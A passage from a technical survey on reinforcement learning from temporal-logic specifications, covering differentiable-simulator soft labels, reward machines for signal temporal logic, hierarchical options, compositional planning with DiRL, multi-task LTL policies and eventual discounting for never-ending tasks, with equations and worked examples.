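They tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated drone in spaces full of obstacles, with up to 12 regions to visit. Agents that trained a separate policy for each stretch between subgoals succeeded in nearly 100% of trials. All the baselines had a success rate of zero, including one that used straight-line distance and one that used the same path rewards but trained a single policy for the whole route. Path rewards alone were therefore not enough on these tasks.

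The method needs a map of the obstacles, though not a model of the robot's dynamics. A new layout requires a new route and new training. Its theorem is also weak, because it guarantees only that the best policy succeeds with a probability above zero.

### Gradients through a simulator

Some physics simulators are differentiable, so software can calculate gradients that show how a small change in an action would change everything that follows. Policy updates based on these gradients are much less noisy than those from a policy-gradient method that only compares sampled returns. But the gradients can't pass through an ordinary automaton, because its labels jump from false to true and have zero slope on either side of the jump.

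Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic Using Differentiable Simulation*, replace each label with a probability. If an event is true when $g(s) > 0$, its probability is

$$P(\text{event} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(s)}}$$

Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of each complete label $L$, and the automaton state becomes a list of probabilities $b_t(u)$:

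$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_{L\,:\,\delta_u(u,L)=u'} P(L \mid s_t)$$

The reward is proportional to the total probability of the accepting states. The update resembles the one for noisy detectors, but here the position is known exactly and the uncertainty only smooths the reward.

In the corridor, moving closer now raises the probability of being at the coffee machine, from 0.05 at position 4 to 0.27 at position 2. At position 10, the slope is only about 0.0001, so that part of the corridor is still a plateau. The smoothing can also create false progress. A robot that waits at position 2 for three steps is counted as having coffee with probability $1 - 0.73^3 \approx 0.61$, although it never reached the machine. Bozkurt and colleagues note that the formula keeps its exact meaning only if the probability is exactly 0 or 1 beyond some margin. A narrow margin prevents false progress but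 also removes the slope further away.

One example of the remaining difficulty is a car that travels at 10 m/s and must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 m ahead, without entering the grass beyond it. With a constant deceleration $a$, the car stops after $50/a$ metres, so any value between 2.5 and 5 m/s² works. Outside this range, the return is nearly flat even with soft labels, and noisy gradient estimates can push the agent the wrong way. The simulator's more precise gradients help most there.

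Bozkurt and colleagues tested four simulated robots, with five random seeds per method. Three of the robots had legs and had to stay above a safe height, speed up and then stop. The fourth, a cart with a pole, had to move the pole's tip to two heights in order. On the cart, two algorithms that use simulator gradients reached returns above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. SAC, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, learned nothing useful in 100 million steps, and one of the five PPO runs also failed. On the two-legged robot, the gradient-based algorithms exceeded 0.9, while PPO settled on a worse policy and SAC got stuck in poor local optima.

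Without soft labels, the gradient-based algorithms mostly did worse than PPO and SAC, which did no better with soft labels than with ordinary ones. The advantage therefore came from combining a smooth reward with an algorithm that can use its gradient.

The same technique works with reward machines. On one of Toro Icarte and colleagues' running-robot tasks, it reached a return of about 15,400 after three million steps, compared with about 8,300 for CRM. Bozkurt and colleagues took the CRM figure from the earlier paper, and the two methods used different learning algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to soft labels.

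The method needs a differentiable simulator and continuous states, so it would not work in the grid version of the office. It also does not solve the wall problem, because if $g$ uses straight-line distance, its gradient still points into the wall.

### Deadlines and getting stuck

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits to the temporal operators, as in "return to the centre within 30 steps". The robustness of an STL formula depends on when events happened, so an agent that sees only its current position cannot predict its reward. Adding all past positions to the state would fix this, but would make the state very large in long tasks.

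*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) instead translates the formula into an automaton with clocks. The method again uses soft labels but needs no simulator gradients. In one example, an agent must stay between positions 3 and 5 and return within one time unit whenever it leaves. At position 3.1, just inside the boundary, the agent counts as inside with probability 0.6. The other 0.4 splits equally between two requirements. One half starts a new clock to check that the agent returns in time, and the other half continues to watch for future departures. The agent's reward is 0.1 times the total probability of the accepting states, here $0.1 \times (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.08$.

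Any policy with the maximum return of 1 provably satisfies the formula with probability 1. But each new clock needs its own entry in memory. Bozkurt and colleagues allowed 50 entries, and once the memory is full, the agent permanently loses the reward attached to any further entry.

PPO agents were trained on five control tasks, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. The agent had to visit a region on the right and then one on the left without going too far in either direction. In a harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Other PPO agents received the robustness score as a reward at every step and had either up to 500 past positions as input or a recurrent network.

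Agents with the reward machine soon satisfied the easier formula every time, and they satisfied the harder one at or near the best possible rate. The other agents did much worse on the harder formula. With ordinary labels instead of soft ones, agents succeeded about as often but by smaller margins. The automaton's memory and reward structure therefore seem to have mattered more than the graded distances.

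A designer can also use STL to detect that an agent is stuck. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to a region on the left and then to one on the right. The agents earned a reward of 2 per step after reaching the left region and 10 per step in the right one. Some stayed on the left and collected the smaller reward.

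The researchers added a formula that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. The episode normally lasts 500 steps, so ending it early lowers the return of an agent that stays on the left by at most about 200. Yet all 10 training runs with the formula reached a return of about 3,000, while some runs without it remained at about 800. To write such a formula, the designer has to know in advance where the agent is likely to get stuck.

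## Splitting the task into separately learned parts

Most of the methods described so far train a single policy for the whole task. The automaton also lets a designer train a separate policy for each stage and combine them afterwards. Each policy then has a short task with its own reward, but the best way to finish one stage can depend on what comes next.

### One option per transition

An option is a policy with its own starting and stopping conditions. In hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced alongside CRM, the agent learns one option for each pair of connected automaton states. The task of bringing coffee and mail to the office needs five:

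- fetch the coffee first,
- fetch the mail first,
- fetch the mail when already carrying coffee,
- fetch the coffee when already carrying mail,
- go to the office with both.

The general method also has options for staying in the same automaton state and for reaching failure. Toro Icarte and colleagues left these out of their experiments because no good policy needs them.

The option for moving from automaton state $u$ to $u^*$ can start at any position while the automaton is in $u$. It stops when the automaton leaves $u$ or the episode ends. Its reward is the reward machine's own output plus

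$$\begin{cases} r^+ & \text{if the automaton moves from } u \text{ to } u^* \\ r^- & \text{if it moves from } u \text{ to any other state} \\ 0 & \text{if it stays in } u \end{cases}$$

In the grid experiments, $r^+$ was 1 and $r^-$ was 0. As in CRM, each step in the environment trains every option, not only the one the agent is following.

A high-level policy chooses which option to follow and learns from the original reward. If an option starts in position $s$, runs for $k$ steps, collects a discounted reward $R$ and ends in $s'$ with the automaton in $u'$, the update is

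$$q(s,u,u^*) \leftarrow q(s,u,u^*) + \alpha \left[ R + \gamma^k \max_{v} q(s',u',v) - q(s,u,u^*) \right]$$

where $v$ ranges over the options available in $u'$. This policy makes one decision per stage, so the four-move coffee delivery from cell (4, 6) needs only two decisions.

HRM therefore shortens the distance to reward at both levels. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the coffee option gives the move towards the machine a value of 0.5 on the first visit, before the robot has delivered anything. After the first delivery, the high-level value of going to the office from the coffee machine is $0.5 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.41$. On the second delivery, the value of choosing the coffee option rises to about 0.18, whereas ordinary Q-learning needed four deliveries to give the first move any value.

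The advantage grows with the number of stages. In the earlier example with four subgoals that the agent can only find in order, an agent using CRM has nothing to learn from for about 10,000 episodes. With HRM, the agent earns the first option's bonus after about 10 episodes and completes the task after about 40 if one success is enough to learn each option. But within each option, the agent still has to find the next subgoal by exploring.

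### The nearest coffee machine

Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 0 to 10. The robot is in cell 4, there are coffee machines in cells 1 and 8, and the office is in cell 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two machines compare as follows.

| Coffee machine | Moves to the coffee | Moves to finish the task | Return for the option | Return for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3 | 12 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
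| Cell 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The coffee option earns its bonus sooner at cell 1, so it learns to go there, and the delivery takes twice as long as it should. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such options myopic. With CRM, the target for the move that fetches the coffee includes the value of the robot's next position with coffee in hand, which is higher near the office, whereas the option's target includes nothing after the bonus.

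The high-level policy can't correct this mistake, because both machines cause the same automaton transition and so share an option. A designer could give each machine its own event and automaton state, such as "has coffee from cell 8", so that the high-level policy could choose between two options. This works for a few distinct places, but it would be much harder for a continuous quantity such as the robot's speed on arrival.

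Toro Icarte and colleagues found, as expected, that in the office and the Minecraft-like grid, HRM learned faster than CRM at first but often settled on worse policies. The same happened when agents learned all ten water-world tasks. Adding potential-based shaping made HRM worse in the office, and the researchers were not certain why.

### Two tasks for a running robot

Toro Icarte and colleagues also used two tasks in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, to test when each method works best. They trained all the agents with DDPG and averaged the results over 20 runs.

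In the first task, the robot had to run back and forth between points A and B as many times as possible in 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using force. Agents with CRM completed about nine laps by the end of training, compared with about six for HRM. The CRM robot learned to slow down before each turn, while the HRM robot ran at full speed until it reached the point and then needed several more steps to stop and turn round. DDPG without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

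In the second task, the robot had to run through points B, C, D and E to reach F. It received a reward of 1,000 at F and otherwise only the force penalty. HRM reached F in under 90 steps. CRM reached F in about 120 steps in some runs, but its results were unreliable.

Two properties of the tasks explain these results. One is whether the fastest way to finish a stage is also a good start to the next. Arriving at point C at full speed helps if the robot is going on to D, but arriving at B that fast is a mistake if it has to turn back. The other is whether the robot can earn a relabelled reward before it can do the whole task. In the first task, a robot heading for B may reach A by accident, and CRM can use that step to learn about reaching A. In the second task, every relabelled reward requires reaching F, so CRM has no rewards to learn from until the robot gets there.

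A designer can check both properties before training. HRM is a good choice when the state in which the agent finishes one stage doesn't make the next one harder. If the agent often completes one stage while attempting another, CRM is a good choice. Both methods will have difficulty when neither condition holds, for example when a robot must turn after every stage and reaches the last stage only by completing the others.

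### Planning with learned success rates

HRM's high-level policy learns by trial and error which option to choose. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) replaced this policy with a search for the most reliable route through the task. Its algorithm, DiRL, first turns the specification into a graph without cycles. Each vertex is a region of the environment, such as a room the robot must reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to another while obeying any safety rules. The number of vertices grows only in proportion to the length of the specification.

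DiRL trains a separate policy for each edge it considers and estimates the probability $P(e)$ that the policy completes edge $e$. It then gives the edge a cost of

$$c(e) = -\ln P(e)$$

Adding these costs along a path is equivalent to multiplying the success probabilities, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can find it by always extending the lowest-cost unfinished path. DiRL trains an edge's policy only when the search needs that edge's cost, which avoids training on parts of the graph that the agent will never use.

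Each policy also needs to be trained from suitable starting states. For example, a robot might enter a room only through its left door, while the next policy has learned to leave from the centre. DiRL runs the policies it has already trained, records where they enter each region, and trains the next policies from those states, so that the starting states in training match the ones the robot will encounter when it follows the finished plan.

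This matching does not remove myopia. In the first HalfCheetah task, the next policy would learn to recover from arriving at full speed, but the previous policy would not learn to slow down. Similarly, DiRL's policy for fetching coffee could still go to the nearer machine.

### An easy first step to a dead end

In one of Jothimurugan and colleagues' examples, a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then go to the top-right one, while avoiding an obstacle on the left side. The bottom-right room is easier to reach, but walls block the direct route from there to the top-right room. The specification doesn't include the walls, so DiRL has to learn about them through training.

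Suppose the trained policies have these success rates:

| Edge | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Start to bottom right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Start to top left | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Bottom right to top right | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Top left to top right | 0.90 | 0.11 |

DiRL first trains the two policies that leave the start. The bottom-right room has the lower cost, so the algorithm trains the policy from there to the top right and finds a total cost of 3.05. It then continues from the top-left room, whose cost of 0.22 is now the lowest, and finds a path to the top right with a total cost of 0.33. DiRL returns this path, which has a success rate of $0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$. The path through the bottom-right room has a more reliable first edge but would succeed only about 5% of the time.

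DiRL solves the problem of the four forks by comparing complete paths. Unlike a progress bonus, it doesn't have to make the first step attractive enough to compete with an easier alternative. The drawback is that it spends time training a policy for the dead end.

Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the chosen plan succeeds with probability at least $e^{-c}$, where $c$ is its total cost. But the plan may not be the best one, because Dijkstra's algorithm guarantees a shortest path only when edge costs are fixed, and here the cost of an edge depends on how the robot arrived. A slightly less reliable route into a room might leave the robot much better placed for the next stage, but DiRL keeps only the most reliable route. The robot also follows the same sequence of regions no matter where it enters a room, even if a different sequence would be better from some positions.

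The experiments covered a nine-room building, a 16-room building and a simulated robot arm. In the nine-room building, most methods learned to reach one of two rooms. When one of those rooms led to a dead end, DiRL still learned the task, while QRM, HRM and most of the other methods failed. In the 16-room building, DiRL learned all five increasingly long specifications, and no other method got beyond the second. DiRL's training time grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges, as we would expect if each stage takes a similar amount of practice. On the robot arm, DiRL learned to approach, grasp, lift and move a block.

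Part of this advantage may come from DiRL's assumption that the simulator can start training from any state the robot has previously visited, which removes much of the difficulty of reaching later stages. Without this ability, the robot would have to use its earlier policies to reach each new starting point. If four earlier policies each succeeded 90% of the time, it would arrive in about 66% of attempts, so this should be practical when the early stages are reliable. DiRL's policies also received distance-based rewards within each edge, so the results do not show that splitting the task is enough when every subgoal is hard to find.

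### Practice on many tasks

An agent trained with HRM or DiRL learns to satisfy one specification, so a warehouse robot may need more training if its list of items changes. Several newer methods train one policy on many randomly chosen specifications so that it can follow a new one without further training. These methods also help with sparse rewards, because the agent can practise on short tasks that it sometimes completes by chance.

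In the four-subgoal example, a task with only the first subgoal would give the agent a reward about once every 10 episodes instead of once every 10,000. If the agent practises reaching each subgoal from many starting positions, and then practises short sequences, it may be able to do the long task without training on it.

The main design choice is how to describe an unfamiliar task to the policy. An automaton state numbered 3 in one task is unrelated to state 3 in another. The table compares four methods.

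| Method | What the policy receives |
|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The part of the formula that still has to be satisfied |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of labels to reach and avoid |
| GenZ-LTL | Only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way |
| StructLTL | A sequence of short logical conditions to reach and avoid |

LTL2Action updates the formula after every label and encodes it with a graph neural network. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the remaining formula becomes "true". Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that this reward works only for tasks that can be completed in finite time. The network also has to learn what "until" and "eventually" mean.

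DeepLTL gets the order of events from an automaton instead. It lists the sequences of labels that would satisfy the task, and a second network, the critic, estimates which sequence the agent is most likely to complete from its current position. Like the edge costs in DiRL, these estimates let the agent reject a sequence that starts easily but can't be completed. Abate and colleagues object that DeepLTL takes too long on complex tasks because it has to build the whole automaton and list all its successful paths. Their method builds each automaton state only when the agent reaches it, and describes the state by the formulas that remain to be satisfied.

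*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) presents StructLTL, which replaces lists of labels with logical conditions. If the events are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the four labels $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,d\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$ become the single condition "$a$ and not $c$". A policy that has learned about $a$ and $c$ separately may then handle a new combination of them.

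During training, a StructLTL agent is given a random sequence of conditions at the start of each episode. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for triggering something it should avoid. The sequences get harder over the course of training but never have more than two steps. Jackermeier and colleagues then tested the agents on sequences of up to 12 steps. Success fell as the sequences got longer but remained high, and StructLTL did better than the methods it was compared with.

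In a separate test, agents trained on conditions with at most two events joined by "and" had to satisfy conditions with three. StructLTL succeeded 77–97% of the time on the six tasks. DeepLTL succeeded 70–78% of the time on three of them but 4–12% on the other three.

### When one subgoal at a time is not enough

GenZ-LTL gives the policy only its current subgoal. This makes learning easier, but as in the example of the nearest coffee machine, the policy can't take later subgoals into account. Abate and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to approach a shelf and then pick up a hammer. If it knows only about the first step, it can't tell which shelf to approach.

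Jackermeier and colleagues tested this in a navigation environment with coloured zones. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the episode. A robot that must visit a purple or yellow zone and then a green one should therefore always choose yellow, even if purple is closer. The table gives the range of success rates on five tasks that don't require looking ahead and three that do.

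| Method | Five ordinary tasks | Three tasks that require looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.18–0.91 | 0.28–0.35 |
| DeepLTL | 0.85–0.96 | 0.78–0.89 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.92–1.00 | 0.49–0.65 |
| StructLTL | 0.93–0.99 | 0.92–0.94 |

GenZ-LTL did as well as StructLTL on ordinary tasks and finished them in fewer steps. Jackermeier and colleagues attribute this efficiency to a simplified observation that a designer must build for each environment. GenZ-LTL's success rate fell sharply only on tasks where an early choice could make a later subgoal impossible.

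StructLTL uses an attention mechanism to take later subgoals into account. The network starts with a description of the current condition and adjusts it according to the conditions that follow, giving less weight to those further away. CRM does something similar through its value estimates, because the value of a position depends on the stages still to come.

### When a single subgoal is too hard

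Practising shorter tasks helps only if the agent can succeed at the shortest ones. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to pick up coloured cubes and move them to given positions, sometimes with a given rotation. Random movements almost never achieve even one such subgoal.

PlatoLTL adds two components to methods such as StructLTL. The first lets events have numerical parameters, as in "at position $(x, y, z)$". A small network converts the numbers into part of the task description, so the agent can learn about nearby positions together. Dividing space into thousands of separate events would instead require the agent to learn about each one individually.

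The second component is potential-based shaping with rough measures of how close the agent is to its next subgoal, such as the distance between the gripper and a cube. When a subgoal has several parts, using the lowest of their scores can mislead the agent. For example, if the arm must hold a cube at a target position, the agent is rewarded for moving the empty gripper to a point between the cube and the target. Cloete and colleagues therefore let the designer mark "holding the cube" as persistent, which means it usually stays true while the agent works on the other parts.

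Let $h$ be the score for holding the cube and $t$ the score for being at the target, both between −1 and 1. Until the arm holds the cube at the target, the combined score is

$$\begin{cases} -\sigma + (1-\sigma)\,h & \text{if } h < 0 \\ \sigma\, t & \text{if } h \geq 0 \text{ and } t < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, an empty gripper close to the cube, with $h = -0.2$, scores −0.6. An arm that holds the cube far from the target, with $t = -0.9$, scores −0.45. Grasping the cube therefore always improves the score, wherever the target is.

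Without shaping, every method had a success rate near zero on the arm tasks, even after training on many specifications. With shaping, PlatoLTL succeeded 75.7–97.1% of the time. Shaping also sped up learning for two simulated drones that sometimes had to occupy two specified positions at the same time. It made little difference for a walking robot among coloured zones or an agent on a grid, where exploration was not the main difficulty. Training on many tasks can therefore replace exploration across stages, but the agent still needs guidance within a hard stage.

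### Unfamiliar specifications

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on specifications similar to those used in training and on unfamiliar ones. Besides LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, it tested GCRL-LTL, which searches the automaton for a sequence of subgoals, and RAD-embeddings, which learns to represent automata before it trains the policy. The environments were a grid of letters, a robot among coloured zones and a robot arm that had to reach coloured regions. Each table cell gives the success rate on familiar specifications, then on unfamiliar ones.

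| Method | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.59, 0.01 | 0.58, 0.04 | 0.37, 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76, 0.66 | 0.85, 0.63 | 0.90, 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91, 0.79 | 0.92, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.71 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98, 0.94 | 0.98, 0.96 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to new automaton structures and longer sequences of subgoals. We can partly separate the two causes by estimating the effect of length alone. The familiar specifications have 2.6 subgoals on average and the unfamiliar ones have five. If every subgoal had the same independent chance of success, a success rate of $x$ on the familiar tasks would fall to $x^{5/2.6}$ on the unfamiliar ones.

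For DeepLTL, this predicts 0.70, 0.72 and 0.96 in the three environments, almost exactly the measured rates. The predictions for GenZ-LTL are also within 0.02 of the measured rates. Both methods' policies therefore seem to handle each subgoal about as well in an unfamiliar task as in a familiar one, and fail more often because there are more subgoals. RAD-embeddings does worse than length alone would predict, with a success rate of 0.69 instead of 0.85 in the zones environment. Based on length alone, LTL2Action should succeed about 35% of the time on letters and zones, but it almost never does, so it fails mainly because it doesn't generalize to the new formulas.

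Guo and colleagues also varied the specifications on the letter grid. Some methods succeeded less often when the agent could choose among more letters at each stage, even though extra choices should make the task easier. For LTL2Action and DeepLTL, the unfamiliar form of the instruction evidently hurt more than the extra ways to satisfy it helped. When the agent had to avoid more letters, even GenZ-LTL succeeded less often, but it still broke the fewest rules.

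GenZ-LTL's lead in this benchmark is consistent with its failures in the environment with disappearing zones. In the environments that Guo and colleagues describe, entering one region does not remove another, so a policy that considers only its current subgoal is at much less of a disadvantage.

Performance also fell with more complicated robots, camera images, a limited view and moving zones. Guo and colleagues then used policies trained on one robot to control several robots at once. On tasks that required the robots to be in particular zones simultaneously, GenZ-LTL succeeded 69% of the time, DeepLTL 51% and GCRL-LTL 44%. The policies could not communicate, so one robot could not learn that it should wait for another.

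## Tasks that never end

Some tasks have no last step. For example, an office robot might have to go back and forth between the mail room and the office forever without stepping on a decoration. In LTL on infinite traces, a designer can write this as

$$\mathsf{always}\ \mathsf{eventually}\ m \;\land\; \mathsf{always}\ \mathsf{eventually}\ o \;\land\; \mathsf{always}\ \lnot d$$

"Always eventually $m$" means that at every step the robot must still visit the mail room at some point, so it must go there infinitely often. Bagatella and colleagues describe a similar task, in which a farming robot weeds two fields in turn and must never enter a third.

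### Acceptance by repeated visits

A patrol has no success state that ends the episode, so the accepting state of its automaton marks a completed lap. The automaton changes state when the robot reaches the mail room, and enters the accepting state when the robot then reaches the office. One step later, it returns to its initial state for the next lap. If the robot steps on a decoration, the automaton enters a sink state, which it cannot leave. The robot satisfies the formula if the automaton enters the accepting state infinitely often, whether a lap takes 20 steps or 2,000. Automata with this acceptance rule are called Büchi automata.

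The formula $\mathsf{eventually}\ \mathsf{always}\ y$, which tells an agent to reach a yellow zone and stay there, is harder to track. No finite history shows whether the agent's current stay in the zone is the final one, so a deterministic Büchi automaton cannot express this formula. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) solves the problem by letting the agent declare when the final stay has begun:

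| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | Stays in 0 whatever the label, but the agent can jump to 1 |
| 1 (accepting) | Stays in 1 while the agent is in the yellow zone, otherwise moves to 2 |
| 2 (sink) | Stays in 2 |

In general, an LDBA has two parts. Jumps lead from the first part to the second, which contains all the accepting states. Once the automaton enters the second part, it stays there, and the label alone determines each next state. In the product MDP, a jump is an extra action that changes the automaton state but not the environment. The agent ends up in the sink if it jumps too early and can't reach the accepting state without jumping.

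### Why ordinary discounting fails

The obvious reward is 1 for every step in an accepting state. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show how this goes wrong with ordinary discounting. An agent chooses between two actions. Action A always leads to an accepting state, to which the agent then returns every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to an accepting state where the agent can stay, and otherwise to a sink. The returns are

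$$V_A = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V_B = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, A is worth about 5.3 and B is worth 6. The agent chooses B and fails 40% of the time, although A never fails.

The agent chooses B whenever $\alpha$ is above $1/(1+\gamma)$, which is about 0.53 here. This threshold equals 1/2 only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, though Voloshin and colleagues give 1/2 for every discount factor. The problem gets worse with longer laps. If the agent returns every $k$ steps after choosing A, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^k)$. For 20-step laps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 0.055, so the agent would accept a 94% risk of failure to avoid the slow patrol.

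*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no reward machine with ordinary discounting has the right optimal policy in every environment, even for the task of eventually reaching a goal. The proof compares a quick route that sometimes fails with a slow one that always succeeds. Suppose the quick route reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9, and the slow route reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step. With a reward of 1 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, the expected discounted reward is 0.9 for the quick route and about 0.09 for the slow one, so the optimal policy takes the route that can fail. A larger $\gamma$ would fix this example, but an even slower route would bring the problem back.

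Maximising the average reward per step works for reaching a goal and for staying safe. However, Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine defined only over events works for "infinitely often $b$" in every environment. The event $b$ can happen infinitely often and still be so rare that it hardly affects the average. They left open whether a designer could always build a suitable machine for a particular set of environment states.

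### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues keep the reward of 1 and change what counts as time. In eventual discounting, the discount factor applies only after a visit to an accepting state:

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,n_i}\, \mathbf{1}\{u_i \text{ is accepting}\}\right]$$

where $u_i$ is the automaton state at step $i$ and $n_i$ is the number of accepting visits before that step. The first visit is worth 1, the second $\gamma$ and the third $\gamma^2$, however long the agent takes between them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, action A is now worth 10 and action B only 6.

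A run with $n$ accepting visits in total earns $(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. After multiplying by $1-\gamma$, a run that satisfies the formula scores exactly 1, and a failing run scores $1-\gamma^n$. The expected score is therefore the probability of satisfying the formula plus an error from failing runs that first completed some laps. Let $m$ be the highest average number of accepting visits on failing runs under any policy. Voloshin and colleagues prove that if $\pi_\gamma$ is the best policy under eventual discounting, then

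$$\max_\pi P(\pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi) - P(\pi_\gamma \text{ satisfies } \varphi) \;\leq\; 2m \ln\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

For $m = 10$, the loss is at most 0.20 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.02 with $\gamma = 0.999$.

The bound is useless if some policy completes very many laps before it fails. Suppose one robot has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a decoration on each lap. It will certainly break one eventually, so its probability of satisfying the formula is zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it still scores 0.9999, which is higher than the score of a second robot that patrols forever with probability 0.99 and otherwise fails at once. The second robot scores higher only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.9999. Many designers would prefer the first robot, even though the second is more likely to satisfy the formula.

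With finitely many states and actions, $m$ is finite and some $\gamma$ below 1 is close enough to 1, but a designer who does not know $m$ cannot tell how close $\gamma$ must be. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* makes the same criticism of earlier methods for LTL, whose guarantees depend on hyperparameters that nobody knows how to set.

Under ordinary discounting, the value of a cell falls with its distance from the reward, so the agent can follow rising values towards it. Eventual discounting also removes this signal. Two cells have the same value if the robot will complete its lap from both, even if one is much further away. All policies that satisfy the formula have the same return, and all policies that never complete a lap have a return of zero. Bagatella and colleagues describe this as a sparse reward with a potentially flat value landscape. Training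 episodes of limited length restore some preference for speed, because a faster robot fits in more laps, but only after the robot has completed one.

### Counterfactual replay for LTL

To help the agent learn more from each run, Voloshin and colleagues extended CRM's relabelling to LDBAs in a method called LTL-guided counterfactual experience replay (LCER). For Q-learning, the agent copies each step once for every automaton state, as in CRM, and adds an example of every available jump. It doesn't have to try the jumps, because their effects are known from the automaton.

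A policy-gradient method needs the return of a whole run, so separate relabelled steps are not enough. LCER replays the run's labels from each possible starting state of the automaton, then adds versions with a jump at each step where one is available. Suppose an agent wanders for 59 steps, enters the yellow zone on step 60 and stays there until step 100. If it jumps on arrival, it earns a reward on every later step, but if it jumps much earlier, it ends up in the sink. The agent can thus learn when to jump from a single run in which it never jumped.

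Voloshin and colleagues tested LCER on two grids, a continuous plane and a simplified driving simulator, using Q-learning for discrete actions and PPO for continuous ones. LCER sped up learning in all of them except the driving simulator. They judged the final policies by looking at trajectories, because nobody has a general way to calculate the probability of satisfying the specification in continuous environments.

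Like CRM, LCER gives the agent nothing to learn from at first if it can reach the last subgoal only by completing the others.

### Rewarding progress around a cycle

The sparsity does more harm when the agent can earn an easier reward elsewhere. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, consider agents that must satisfy a formula and also maximise an ordinary reward, such as one for saving energy. The agent maximises

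$$R_\pi + \lambda V_\pi$$

where $R_\pi$ is the return from the ordinary reward, $V_\pi$ is the return under eventual discounting and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the formula. In their FlatWorld environment, an agent on a plane must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region while avoiding a blue one. Small purple regions give a bonus. The agent finds these long before it completes its first lap, and settling near them is a local optimum.

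Cycle Experience Replay (CyclER) replaces the reward for accepting visits with rewards for progress towards them:

1. Before training, a search through the automaton lists the accepting paths, which lead from the initial state to an accepting state, and the accepting cycles, which lead from one accepting visit to the next. The search leaves out any route with a smaller loop inside it.
2. The algorithm compares each run with every listed route. On a route with $|c|$ transitions, each transition earns $1/|c|$ the first time the agent takes it.
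3. When the agent reaches an accepting state or the run ends, the algorithm picks the route with the highest total and assigns its rewards to the steps just taken.
4. After an accepting visit, every transition can earn a reward again, and the algorithm uses the cycles instead of the initial paths.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a run of four steps. The agent reaches the red region on the second step and the green region on the fourth, but does not get to the yellow one. The automaton checks off red, green and yellow in that order. For a task that repeats forever, this is equivalent to allowing any order. Three accepting paths are relevant:

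| Accepting path | Reward for red | Reward for green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three regions at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, then green and yellow at once | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Red, then green, then yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

CyclER uses the third path, so the agent earns 2/3 for a run that would earn nothing under eventual discounting alone.

The first two paths are physically impossible because the regions don't overlap. CyclER does not require this information, but the impossible paths still distort the rewards. If the agent had reached only the red region, the second path would have the highest total, 1/2, so reaching green as well adds only 1/6 instead of 1/3. Giving the software a list of possible labels, as for the coffee-and-mail task, would remove these paths.

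The agent earns a reward for each transition only once per lap, so it cannot collect rewards forever in a loop that never reaches an accepting state. The reward depends on which transitions the agent has already taken, so the policy also receives a record of them as input.

A completed route earns 1 in total, whatever its length. An agent that gets stuck partway keeps what it has earned, so CyclER gives progress bonuses and not potential-based shaping. The bonuses matter less as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because an agent that patrols forever earns $1/(1-\gamma)$ while a partial lap never earns more than 1. Shah and colleagues prove that the return, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, is within $\varepsilon$ of the probability of satisfying the formula if

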